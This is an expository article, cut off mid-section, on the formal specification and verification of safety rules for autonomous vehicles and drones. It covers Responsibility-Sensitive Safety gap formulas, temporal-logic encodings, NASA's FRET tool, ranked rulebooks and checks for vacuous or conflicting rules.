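# Formal specification and verification of safety-critical autonomy logic, and the open publication of specifications

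## Autonomy logic, specifications, models and proofs

Formal specification means stating what a system must do in a mathematical language in which each statement has one exact meaning. Formal verification means using logic to prove that a design or program meets the specification, or to find a case in which it fails. Companies use both for computer hardware and software; *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the users. Researchers also apply them to machines that choose their own actions, such as driverless cars, drones, satellites and rescue robots.

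*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision, and an action as safety-critical if its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Autonomy logic, or decision logic, is the software that chooses an autonomous system's next action from its sensor data. A specification is a text, so a developer can publish it and let outsiders check the rules. Mobileye, which builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems, did this in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving.

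### Sensing, planning and acting

Robotics engineers divide the work of such a machine into three stages. Sensing turns the output of cameras, radar and other instruments into an estimate of what surrounds the machine. Planning, the stage that is the autonomy logic, picks the next action, such as changing lanes, overtaking a car or turning back to base. Acting converts that choice into steering angles and motor currents. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, uses this division for cars.

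Aircraft have similar layers. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an unmanned aircraft as an airframe, an autopilot that can fly to any given destination, and a decision-maker that steps in only when the destination changes or something goes wrong. The paper keeps the decision-maker separate because it is much easier to prove properties of a program that moves among a limited number of distinct situations. The autopilot deals with a continuous and possibly infinite range of speeds and positions, while the decision-maker mostly works from yes-or-no facts, such as whether the fuel has dropped below a threshold.

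Functional safety deals with hardware failures and software bugs. Its main standard in the car industry is ISO 26262, which sets target failure rates for hardware and prescribes how teams should develop and test software. Nominal safety concerns whether the machine's decisions are safe when everything works as designed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with perfect functional safety could still drive into everything around it. The distinction is less clear for software than for brakes, because people also call a bad driving rule a bug. If the code did what its designers specified and the car still pulled out in front of a lorry, the fault can be treated as nominal.

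### Policy, specification, model, program, machine

Suppose a company wants its drone to stay out of a no-fly zone. "The no-fly rule" could mean any of five things, and it is easy to prove something about one and claim it for another.

| What it is | In the drone example |
|---|---|
| Policy: a safety rule in ordinary language | "The drone must not enter the no-fly zone around the airfield." |
| Formal specification: required behaviour in mathematical language | At every moment $d > 0$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the drone to the edge of the zone, negative inside it. |
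| Model: a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings | Once a second the drone compares $d$ with 20. If $d$ is larger, it may fly up to 10 metres in any direction in the next second. Otherwise it hovers or backs away. |
| Program: the code that runs | Software on the flight computer, which also reads the satellite-navigation receiver, watches the battery and handles the radio link. |
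| Machine: the physical thing in the world | An aircraft with a certain weight and worn propellers, in wind, near a real airfield. |

(Engineers also call the planning software of a car its "driving policy". In the terms of the table, that is a program.)

The model is small enough to verify by hand. If the drone starts more than 10 metres outside the zone, $d$ starts above 10. When $d$ is above 20, one second of flight reduces it by at most 10 metres, so it stays above 10. When $d$ is between 10 and 20, the drone hovers or retreats, so $d$ does not shrink. Every second that begins with $d$ above 10 therefore also ends that way, so $d$ stays above 10 throughout the flight and never reaches 0. This proof covers infinitely many flights, which no programme of test flying could do.

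This argument connects only the model and the formal specification, not the other pairs. Only people can judge whether the specification matches the policy, for example whether crossing the zone at 3,000 metres counts as entering it, or whether an ambulance drone is exempt. Connecting the model to the program requires either a further proof, which engineers call refinement, or testing. If a programmer types 8 where the model has 20, the proof about the model does not cover the program. No proof covers the machine itself, because physical things such as gusts of wind are not mathematical objects. Engineers therefore have to measure how well the machine fits the model.

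Every result in this field therefore has the same form: under assumptions $A$, model $M$ satisfies specification $S$, or in symbols

$$A, M \models S.$$

Wing writes $E$ for the environment instead of $A$ and $P$ for the property instead of $S$, and explains that including the environment makes the assumptions explicit. The drone proof has at least four assumptions: the drone starts more than 10 metres out, it never covers more than 10 metres in a second, it holds its position when it hovers, and its reading of $d$ is exact. If an error in the navigation receiver makes that reading 15 metres too high, a drone 16 metres from the zone computes 31 and flies on. At 6 metres it computes 21 and flies on again, and a second later it is 4 metres inside. The theorem is still true, because it assumes an exact reading of $d$.

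For most software the assumptions are easier to defend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that the correctness of traditional software is relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas robots work in surroundings that their designers know only in part. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) doubt that anyone could even list all the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour traffic. A cautious modeller might let the other cars do anything, but then the verification tool reports many crashes that would never happen. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) also acknowledges that a faithful model of the environment may be difficult or impossible to provide.

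One can assume less about the world, but then one can prove less. Fisher, Dennis and Webster checked the decision logic of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. They made no assumptions about what the sensors would report and had the verification tool try both cases, survivor detected and survivor not detected. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. A "belief" here is an entry in the program's store of facts, and it may be wrong, for instance when a survivor lies under rubble. A rescue service would want the stronger theorem that either the robot finds the person or the area really is empty, but proving it requires assuming that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work.

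### Three kinds of tool

Hand proofs quickly become impractical for systems more complex than the drone example, so engineers use software. In Seshia and colleagues' general scheme, the tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no depending on whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If the answer is no, the tool usually also returns a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the property.

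Model checking is the most direct version. The checker takes a model that defines every possible run of the system and a property, commonly written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always or eventually. It explores all the runs and, if one breaks the property, prints it. With distances rounded to whole metres, the drone model has few enough states for a laptop to visit them all. If the threshold is 8 by mistake, the checker might print a run in which the drone is 19 metres from the zone, then 9 metres, then 1 metre inside it, so an engineer can see at once what went wrong. The method struggles with large models because each variable the modeller adds multiplies the number of states. Some checkers skip the hand-made model and work on the program itself. Fisher, Dennis and Webster did this by extending a checker for Java programs to handle goals and beliefs. This narrows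 the gap between model and code, but the environment must still be modelled.

A constraint solver takes a formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true, reports that none exist, or runs out of time. Engineers use it to search for a counterexample, such as a $d$ above 10 from which one permitted move leads to a $d$ of 10 or less. If the solver reports that no such values exist, the main step of the drone proof is complete for all real numbers, with no rounding. SAT solvers handle unknowns that are either true or false, and SMT solvers add arithmetic and other theories. Seshia and colleagues consider both central to the field's advances, so the boundary between solvers and the other tools is not sharp.

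Theorem proving requires more work from its users. They supply definitions, a claim and a good deal of guidance on how to prove it, and software checks each step of the resulting proof against the rules of logic. The method can handle claims that have no size limit, such as a rule for any number of drones and zones of any shape. However, it takes expert labour, and when an attempt stalls, the user may not know whether the claim is false or only hard to prove. It has still been used to verify some large systems, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the control software of some driverless metro lines.

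### Verification, validation and the safety case

All of these tools do verification, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines as establishing that a system "conforms to the specified requirements". Validation checks that the requirements were the right ones and that the model fits reality. In the drone example, the induction on $d$ is verification, while asking the airfield's controllers whether height matters and measuring how far the drone drifts while it hovers are both validation. Wing observes that the verifier must initially assume that the environment model and the property are correct, but that work on the proof may then force changes to either of them or to the system model. A failed proof can therefore expose a badly written requirement, but a successful proof does not show that the requirement was good.

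Regulators need something broader than a theorem, so engineers write a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. In its vocabulary for automated vehicles, *safety case* (2023), the British standards body BSI uses "acceptably safe" instead, which is more accurate because nobody can show that a moving vehicle carries no risk. Both definitions tie the argument to a stated use and place. A formal proof can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside test results, sensor measurements and maintenance records.

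In June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, and officials expect them to take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The 2017 observation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that no standard existed for the safety of an automated vehicle's decisions is therefore out of date. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page that follows the proposal through the UN's committees, lists a comprehensive safety case, virtual, track and road testing, and in-service monitoring among the manufacturer's duties. The page also records that in March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the drafts depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

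### Why testing alone falls short

In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judge testing and simulation alone to be insufficient for autonomous robots. A short lemma in the RSS paper shows why it is not enough to drive a car for a long time and count the accidents.

Suppose a car causes a fatal accident with probability $p$ in each hour of driving, independently of the other hours. The chance of $n$ hours without one is $(1-p)^n$. Now test for $n = 1/p$ hours, the time in which one would expect a single fatal accident. The lemma states that for any $p$ below 0.1

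$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

For the very small values of $p$ that matter here, the true figure is close to $e^{-1}$, or 37%. So more than a third of the time the car finishes the tests without a crash, and the testers cannot tell it from a car that never crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, or per 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. By the lemma, even driving that far would not establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. For a car a thousand times safer, the figure is 30 billion miles. Reducing the chance of a false pass to 5% takes about three times as many miles in each case. They add that the count must start again after any change to the planning software, even a single line, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new fault.

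The three authors worked for Mobileye and were promoting RSS as an alternative, so they had an interest in making mileage look hopeless. The algebra does not depend on that interest, but the target does. The factor of a thousand is their own estimate of what society would demand, inspired by airbags and aviation standards, and it accounts for the whole difference between 30 million and 30 billion miles.

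Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has passed the smaller number. Its reported mileage by city adds up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, which is nine times 30 million but only about 1% of 30 billion. By the company's own count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An outside research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so a comparison based on them needs far fewer miles. Such a comparison supports a claim about average performance on the roads these cars have driven. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results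 to the driverless vehicles studied, and neither figure is enough to certify future software.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue against using simulation as an easier way to accumulate the missing miles. A simulator could predict the accident rate of one version of the software almost perfectly. A new version might then, once in a hundred million cases, make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If the simulator does not model that confusion, it will miss the resulting crashes, and its accuracy on the old version will not reveal the problem. The argument is sound, but it also applies to proofs, because a proof's model of other drivers can have the same gap. A proof does at least require its assumptions about those drivers to be written down, so readers can dispute them.

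RSS still requires testing because its proofs concern planning. For camera and radar errors, the RSS paper relies on statistics and estimates that this requires on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

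## Turning an English safety rule into a formula

Some safety rules can be written as a one-line formula. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) turns the rule "never be in a collision in traffic" into a formula requiring the car's state to belong to the set of collision-free states at every moment of a chosen period. The formula is exact, but no car on a public road can guarantee it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles. The car can do nothing to stop one of them from driving into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would require it to stay parked.

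RSS therefore aims at something weaker: the car should never be the cause of an accident. Its starting point is the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take "reasonable care" when they do something that could harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case. RSS offers one fixed interpretation, built from five rules:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you cut in.
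3. Use your right-of-way only when others yield it to you.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing a different one.

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) mentions the criticism that RSS aims to keep the car free of blame when it should aim to avoid accidents altogether. Rule 5 partly answers this by requiring a car to evade a crash that somebody else is about to cause.

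### "Do not hit someone from behind"

Of the five rules, this one is the easiest to make exact. When one car follows another in a single lane, the rear car can obey the rule only by leaving a gap, and how long the gap must be depends on several things that are not in the English sentence.

RSS assumes that the front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. It also assumes that the rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may accelerate at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. The rear car must then brake at a rate of at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$.

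Formalizing the rule also means deciding whether cars may reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine two cars driving slowly up a hill. The front car slows, starts to roll backwards and hits the car behind. This is a rear-end collision, yet by common sense the front car is to blame. The paper at first assumes that nobody drives backwards, then adds a separate definition for cars moving towards each other, where "front" and "rear" no longer mean anything. In that case both cars must brake, and the one travelling in the wrong direction must brake harder.

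With these choices made, Definition 1 of the RSS paper can state when a gap is safe. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ during the response time and then brakes by at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars do not collide whenever both keep to these limits. Lemma 2 gives the smallest such gap. It is the longest distance $D_r$ that the rear car may need to stop, minus the shortest distance $D_f$ in which the front car can stop:

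$$d_{\min} = \max(0,\; D_r - D_f).$$

Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and let $v_\rho = v_r + a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho$ be the highest speed that the rear car can reach during the response time. Then

$$D_r = \rho\,v_r + \frac{a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho^2}{2} + \frac{v_\rho^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}.$$

The term $\rho\,v_r$ is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its present speed. The term with $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates during that time, and the term with $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ is its braking distance from the speed $v_\rho$. The front car's stopping distance is subtracted because the front car also moves forward before it stops. If the result is negative, as happens when the front car is much faster, it counts as zero. Comparing the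 two stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently, so once the speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, rear acceleration of at most 2 m/s², rear braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s². The four terms are 15, 0.25, 120.125 and 56.25 metres, so

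$$d_{\min} = 15 + 0.25 + 120.125 - 56.25 \approx 79.1 \text{ metres}.$$

These values are only an illustration, because the RSS paper leaves the parameters open. Changing them one at a time shows how much depends on them:

| Assumption changed | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 90.4 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 135.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 127.1 m |
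| The rear car brakes by at least 8 m/s² | 19.1 m |

The same six English words can thus require a gap of 19 metres or one of 135.

### Dangerous situations, proper responses and who sets the numbers

A safe gap can disappear through no fault of the rear car, so RSS also needs a rule for how to respond. On a single lane, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$. On a road with several lanes, it is dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too small, since cars in neighbouring lanes often drive safely side by side.

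The rear car's proper response begins when the situation becomes dangerous. For the next $\rho$ seconds it may drive in any way that keeps its acceleration at or below $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. After that it must brake by at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ for as long as the situation stays dangerous. If it stops, it must not set off again until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove from these definitions that the rear car never hits the front car, as long as the assumptions hold. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* uses the definitions to assign responsibility for a crash to whoever failed to respond properly.

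Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. They argue that these values determine what a driver, human or robotic, may assume about other people. The rear driver cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, so the driver has to assume a limit. If the front car brakes harder than that, the two may crash. Assuming a higher limit makes such crashes rarer but lengthens every gap. At the extreme, drivers would have to treat all the traffic ahead as if it were parked, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow different values for robots, which react faster than people, and for wet or icy roads.

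Another reason to bring in an outside body, which the paper does not give, is that a manufacturer that chooses its own parameters sets the standard it is judged by. Because RSS also assigns blame, the manufacturer influences who pays for a crash. Mobileye's later document takes a softer position, proposing that industry and standards bodies settle the values in joint discussions, "likely facilitated by regulators". Whoever chooses the values, only measurement can show whether they fit real brakes and roads.

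### The same rule in temporal logic

The RSS paper describes the proper response in English sentences that include inequalities. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that nobody can derive the logical consequences of rules in this form, and rewrites them in a logic of obligation and permission. Other researchers use temporal logic, which suits rules about who must do what and for how long.

The basic version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes a run of a system as a sequence of steps. It combines ordinary "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$) with four operators about time:

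- $\Box p$: $p$ is true now and at every later step ("always").
- $\Diamond p$: $p$ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- $\bigcirc p$: $p$ is true at the next step.
- $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$: $q$ becomes true at some point, and $p$ is true until then.

Operators can be nested. For example, $\Box(\textit{request} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{reply})$ means that a reply eventually follows every request. This formula sets no deadline, because LTL counts steps rather than seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the operators, so $\Diamond_{[0,5]}\,p$ means that $p$ becomes true within five seconds. It also adds basic statements that compare measured quantities, such as distances and speeds.

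Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, wrote the RSS rules for highway driving in STL. Let $S$ mean that the gap is safe, and let $a_r$ be the rear car's acceleration. For a single lane, their formula comes down to

$$\Box\big((S \wedge \bigcirc\neg S) \rightarrow \bigcirc P\big)$$

where the proper response $P$ is

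$$\big(S\;\overline{\mathcal{R}}_{[0,\rho)}\; a_r \le a_{\max,\text{accel}}\big) \;\wedge\; \big(S\;\overline{\mathcal{R}}_{[\rho,\infty)}\; a_r \le -a_{\min,\text{brake}}\big).$$

The operator $\overline{\mathcal{R}}$ is a variant of "release". The condition on its right must hold throughout the interval, but only until the condition on its left becomes true. With the numbers from the example, the whole formula reads: "At all times, if the gap is safe now and unsafe at the next measurement, then from that measurement until the gap is safe again, the rear car accelerates by no more than 2 m/s² during the first half second and brakes by at least 4 m/s² after that."

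Even this formula mishandles some cases. If the cars are already too close when the run begins, the gap never changes from safe to unsafe, so the formula requires nothing. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cover that case with a separate subformula. The formula also mishandles stopped cars. With the example's numbers, a rear car standing 30 centimetres behind another stationary car is in a dangerous situation, because the smallest safe gap at standstill is 37.5 centimetres. Taken literally, the second half of $P$ requires the rear car to keep braking at 4 m/s², which a stationary car cannot do. The English version has a special clause for a car at a full stop, and the logical version needs one too, if only in its definition of braking.

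STL can also measure how well a run satisfies a formula. If the gap must stay above 79.1 metres and the smallest gap in a run is 85 metres, the run scores +5.9. If the smallest gap is 70 metres, it scores −9.1. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used such scores to guide a search through simulated traffic for the runs in which the car under test broke the RSS rules most badly. A simple ban on collisions would have been less useful, because the other simulated cars drove with hardly any constraints and some of the crashes were not the tested car's fault.

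### FRET, a restricted English for engineers

Few engineers would want to write $\overline{\mathcal{R}}_{[\rho,\infty)}$. Ordinary requirements can also produce enormous formulas. Sogokon and colleagues repeat a well-known example about a lift, which may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. That one sentence becomes an unwieldy formula of nested "until" operators.

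NASA's Ames Research Center, with several other teams, built an open-source program to deal with this, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Engineers write in a restricted English whose sentences have fixed fields, and the program turns each sentence into temporal logic. The original tool could not express probabilities. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added a field for them, which makes seven. One of their requirements comes from a project on aircraft that taxi, take off and land by themselves, and it concerns a detector for runway incursions, meaning anything on the runway that should not be there:

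| Field | What it fixes | In the runway requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operating modes in which the rule applies | Empty, so the rule always applies |
| Condition | What triggers the rule | whenever *incursion* |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | RunwayIntrusionDetector |
| Shall | A fixed word that marks an obligation | shall |
| Probability | How likely it must be that the system responds on time | with probability > 0.9999 |
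| Timing | When the response is due | within 10 ticks |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy *incursionDetected* |

Component, shall and response are compulsory. FRET turns the sentence into

$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\,G\,(\textit{incursion} \Rightarrow P_{>0.9999}[\,F^{\le 10}\,\textit{incursionDetected}\,])\,\big].$$

$G$ and $F$ are other symbols for "always" and "eventually", and $P_{>0.9999}[\ldots]$ means that the statement in brackets is true with probability above 0.9999. The formula means that whenever there is an incursion on the runway, the detector has a more than 99.99% chance of reporting one within the next ten clock ticks. The outer $P_{\ge 1}$ makes this hold with probability 1.

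People can misread the restricted English because it looks so natural. "Upon incursion" triggers the rule only when an incursion begins, while "whenever incursion" triggers it at every tick while the incursion lasts. If the writer leaves out the timing field, FRET defaults to "eventually", so a requirement that the aircraft shall brake would allow it to brake an hour later. The engineers' original English also did not always match the formulas. It required detection "before" ten time units, but the formula also allows detection at exactly ten. A related requirement specified a probability "greater than 0.99%", which is less than one in a hundred, but the formal version has 0.9999.

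The position of the probability field matters. Mavridou and colleagues considered putting it at the start of the sentence, where it would apply to the whole requirement. Suppose an incursion occurs in only one flight out of 20,000 and the detector never works. The statement "every incursion leads to a detection" is still true of 99.995% of flights, because those flights have no incursion, so the broken detector meets the requirement. If the field comes just before the timing instead, the probability applies only to what happens once there is an incursion.

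Mavridou and colleagues tried the extended language on 391 requirements from published work and from the aviation project, and it could express 334 of them, about 85%. Most of the failures involved time limits such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units", which FRET does not support because its intervals have to start at zero. The researchers had chosen requirements that suit the logic behind the tool, so the share would probably be lower for an arbitrary set of safety rules. The aviation partner, a research centre of the aerospace company RTX, supplied 21 of the requirements, and FRET could express all of them. Agreeing that the formulas meant what the engineers had intended still took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. The partner's feedback was mostly favourable, though a co-author of the paper works there.

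### Vague words and exceptions

The runway requirement came from engineers who could explain what they meant. Traffic law and aviation rules are harder to formalize because they were written for people, who were expected to fill the gaps with their own judgement.

In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried to show that the decision logic of an unmanned aircraft obeys Britain's Rules of the Air, as a human pilot must. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and the team formalised three of them. When two aircraft approach each other head-on, "or approximately so", and there is danger of collision, each must turn right. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. The head-on rule became

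$$\Box(\textit{objectIsApproaching} \rightarrow \textit{direction} = \textit{Right}).$$

The formula omits the words "approximately" and "danger", but their vagueness remains in the variable *objectIsApproaching*. Whoever programs the sensor unit must decide at what angle and distance to set it to true, and the proof covers only what the aircraft does after that decision. Similarly, "told otherwise" became a single yes-or-no variable that stands for air traffic control, ground signals and the pattern of traffic around the aerodrome.

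A team that wants to avoid hiding a vague word in a variable has to define it. Sogokon and colleagues describe how Rizaldi and colleagues formalised German rules on overtaking. One rule forbids drivers who move into the left lane from endangering anyone coming from behind, so Rizaldi and colleagues first had to give "endangered" a precise meaning, a step they called concretisation. Such a definition adds detail to the law, and a court could disagree with it even if a system had been proved to satisfy it. Sogokon and colleagues also mention rules that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, which nobody can yet formalise.

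Researchers have formalised traffic law piece by piece. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules. An early analysis of highway driving under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for example, gave no concrete formulas for most rules of behaviour, including overtaking and right of way. Coverage has since grown. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists temporal-logic versions of the rules for interstate highways and for intersections, both from the roboticist Matthias Althoff's group, and an attempt to have a language model write the formulas.

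A single rule can combine an exact instruction with a vague one. Under rule 171 of Britain's Highway Code, a driver who meets a stop sign and a solid white line must halt before crossing the line, and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The stopping point is clear, but "safe" needs a definition. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) encodes the duty to stop in Logical English, a programming language that reads like ordinary sentences. In this encoding, the car stops at the sign and then queries the program for permission to enter the junction.

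Exceptions are harder to formalise because most of them are unwritten. Webster and colleagues consider an oncoming aircraft that dips its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. If the unmanned aircraft turns right, as the rule requires, the two will probably turn into each other's path. A sensible pilot would turn left. Pilots call this kind of judgement airmanship, and the team concluded that a rule of the form "in situation A, do B" really means "do B unless you believe that B is likely to cause serious trouble". They changed their program to take the other aircraft's intentions into account. The program then violated the formula above, so they rewrote the formula to require a right turn if the other aircraft intends to turn right, with similar versions for a left turn and for an unknown intention. The change is sensible, but the team adapted the specification to fit the program,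 and the proof alone doesn't show whether an aviation authority would accept the new rule.

### Rules that conflict

Webster and colleagues chose their rules partly because two of them can conflict. An aircraft near an aerodrome that meets another one head-on must turn right under one rule and left under the other. Their encoding resolves this by applying the aerodrome rule only when nothing is approaching, a condition that does not appear in the wording they quote from the Rules of the Air. When they removed the corresponding priority from the program, the aircraft began to turn right to avoid the other one and then turned left again.

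Rules can sometimes be designed so that they cannot clash. On a road where all lanes run in parallel, RSS sets an upper limit on a car's acceleration for each nearby car, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how easily a well-meant addition could spoil this. If the rules also required a car to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind, a car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would have to brake and accelerate at once. Such contradictions do arise at junctions, where routes cross at an angle, so RSS needs extra definitions that take account of who has priority.

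*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to search for conflicts between traffic rules by turning each rule into a small automaton with a clock and running the automata side by side. This would reveal conflicts but not resolve them. A common remedy is to rank the rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) reports that an earlier project on Queensland's overtaking rules did this.

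The most developed version of the idea comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule as something that gives every possible course of events a score, which is zero for full compliance and grows with the violation. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could count the seconds a car spends above the limit, or multiply them by the excess speed. This is better than scoring 0 for obeying the limit and 1 for breaking it, because then a car that had briefly exceeded the limit would not lower its score by slowing down. A rulebook is a ranked set of these rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

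A rulebook does not have to rank every rule against every other. In one example, a car finds an obstacle in its lane. It can stay stuck behind it, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. Getting past has the top rank, so staying stuck is the worst choice. If the rulebook does not rank "stay in your lane" against "keep clear of obstacles", it does not determine which of the other two is better. Censi and colleagues see this as a strength because it leaves designers free where the rule-makers have no preference. They hope that national regulations will set the priorities after public debate, and that developers will then fill in the rest. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell from a published rulebook which option the car will take, unless the developer publishes its additions too.

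A complete ranking of rules orders outcomes as a dictionary orders words. The most important rule decides, and the next one matters only in a tie. Althoff's group has recently combined this kind of ordering with STL, in a paper on motion planning that *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites. Censi and colleagues suggest that avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault should rank above avoiding collisions that others cause. The car will then hit an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They say this fully captures the concept of RSS, but it captures only the part about blame, not the safe distances. The method is clear but very strict, because under their definition no amount of harm on a lower rule can outweigh the slightest violation of a higher one. The car would accept a severe crash caused by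 someone else to avoid a scratch for which it was to blame. Designers who want the car to weigh one kind of crash against the other must give both rules the same rank and combine the scores, for example as a weighted sum, and then they have to choose the weights.

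## Checking that the formula says what the policy meant

No proof can show that the formula $d > 0$ matches the policy "the drone must not enter the no-fly zone", because the meaning of the English sentence depends on what its writers wanted. A proof would require a second formula expressing the policy. Someone would then have to compare that formula with the sentence, and adding a third would leave the same problem.

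Engineers can still catch many bad formulas. Software can look for rules that contradict each other, rules that never apply, and rules that no machine could obey, all of which are signs of a mistake. It can also generate example runs for the policy's authors to compare with what they intended.

### Rules that cannot all hold

Suppose a drone operator has two rules for a lost radio link. One requires the drone to hover for 30 seconds, so that the link has time to recover. The other, from a different department, requires it to start landing within 10 seconds:

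$$\Box(\textit{lost} \rightarrow \Box_{[0,30]}\,\textit{hover}), \qquad \Box(\textit{lost} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\textit{land}).$$

A drone cannot hover and land at the same time, so the rules conflict when the link fails. But if an engineer uses a solver to check whether both rules can hold, it reports that they can, because both hold on any flight where the link never fails. The engineer has to add the condition $\Diamond\,\textit{lost}$, which restricts the check to flights where the link does fail. The solver then reports that no such flight satisfies both rules.

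Tools can run this consistency check automatically. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) gives a method for STL rules whose time intervals all have an upper limit.

### Rules that never apply

Another policy requires the drone to start descending within 5 seconds whenever it is above 400 feet. A programmer copies the number into a formula where the height $h$ is in metres:

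$$\Box(h > 400 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,5]}\,\textit{descend}).$$

In the model the drone can climb no higher than 150 metres, or about 490 feet. A model checker reports that the rule is satisfied, even for a drone that stays at 150 metres. The rule holds only because its condition never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. To detect it, an engineer can replace the response with something impossible and run the checker again. If the drone also satisfies $\Box(h > 400 \rightarrow \textit{false})$, it never gets above 400 metres, and the original result is no evidence that it responds as the policy requires.

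The broken runway detector had a milder form of this fault, since it met its requirement because incursions were rare. But a vacuous rule is not always a mistake. A rule might require an alarm when the drone is within 5 metres of the no-fly zone, although the drone in the model never comes closer than 10 metres. The alarm is a sensible precaution in case an assumption fails, so someone has to review each vacuity warning and decide whether the rule is a mistake.

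### Rules that no machine could obey

Now suppose the drone must warn its operator one second before the radio link fails, and must never give a false warning. If each step lasts a second, the formula is

$$\Box(\textit{warn} \leftrightarrow \bigcirc\,\textit{lost}),$$

where $\leftrightarrow$ means "exactly when". The rule is consistent, because there are flights on which a warning comes before every failure and at no other time. It is not vacuous either. But the drone must decide whether to warn before it knows what the link will do. If it warns, the link may hold, and if it stays silent, the link may fail.

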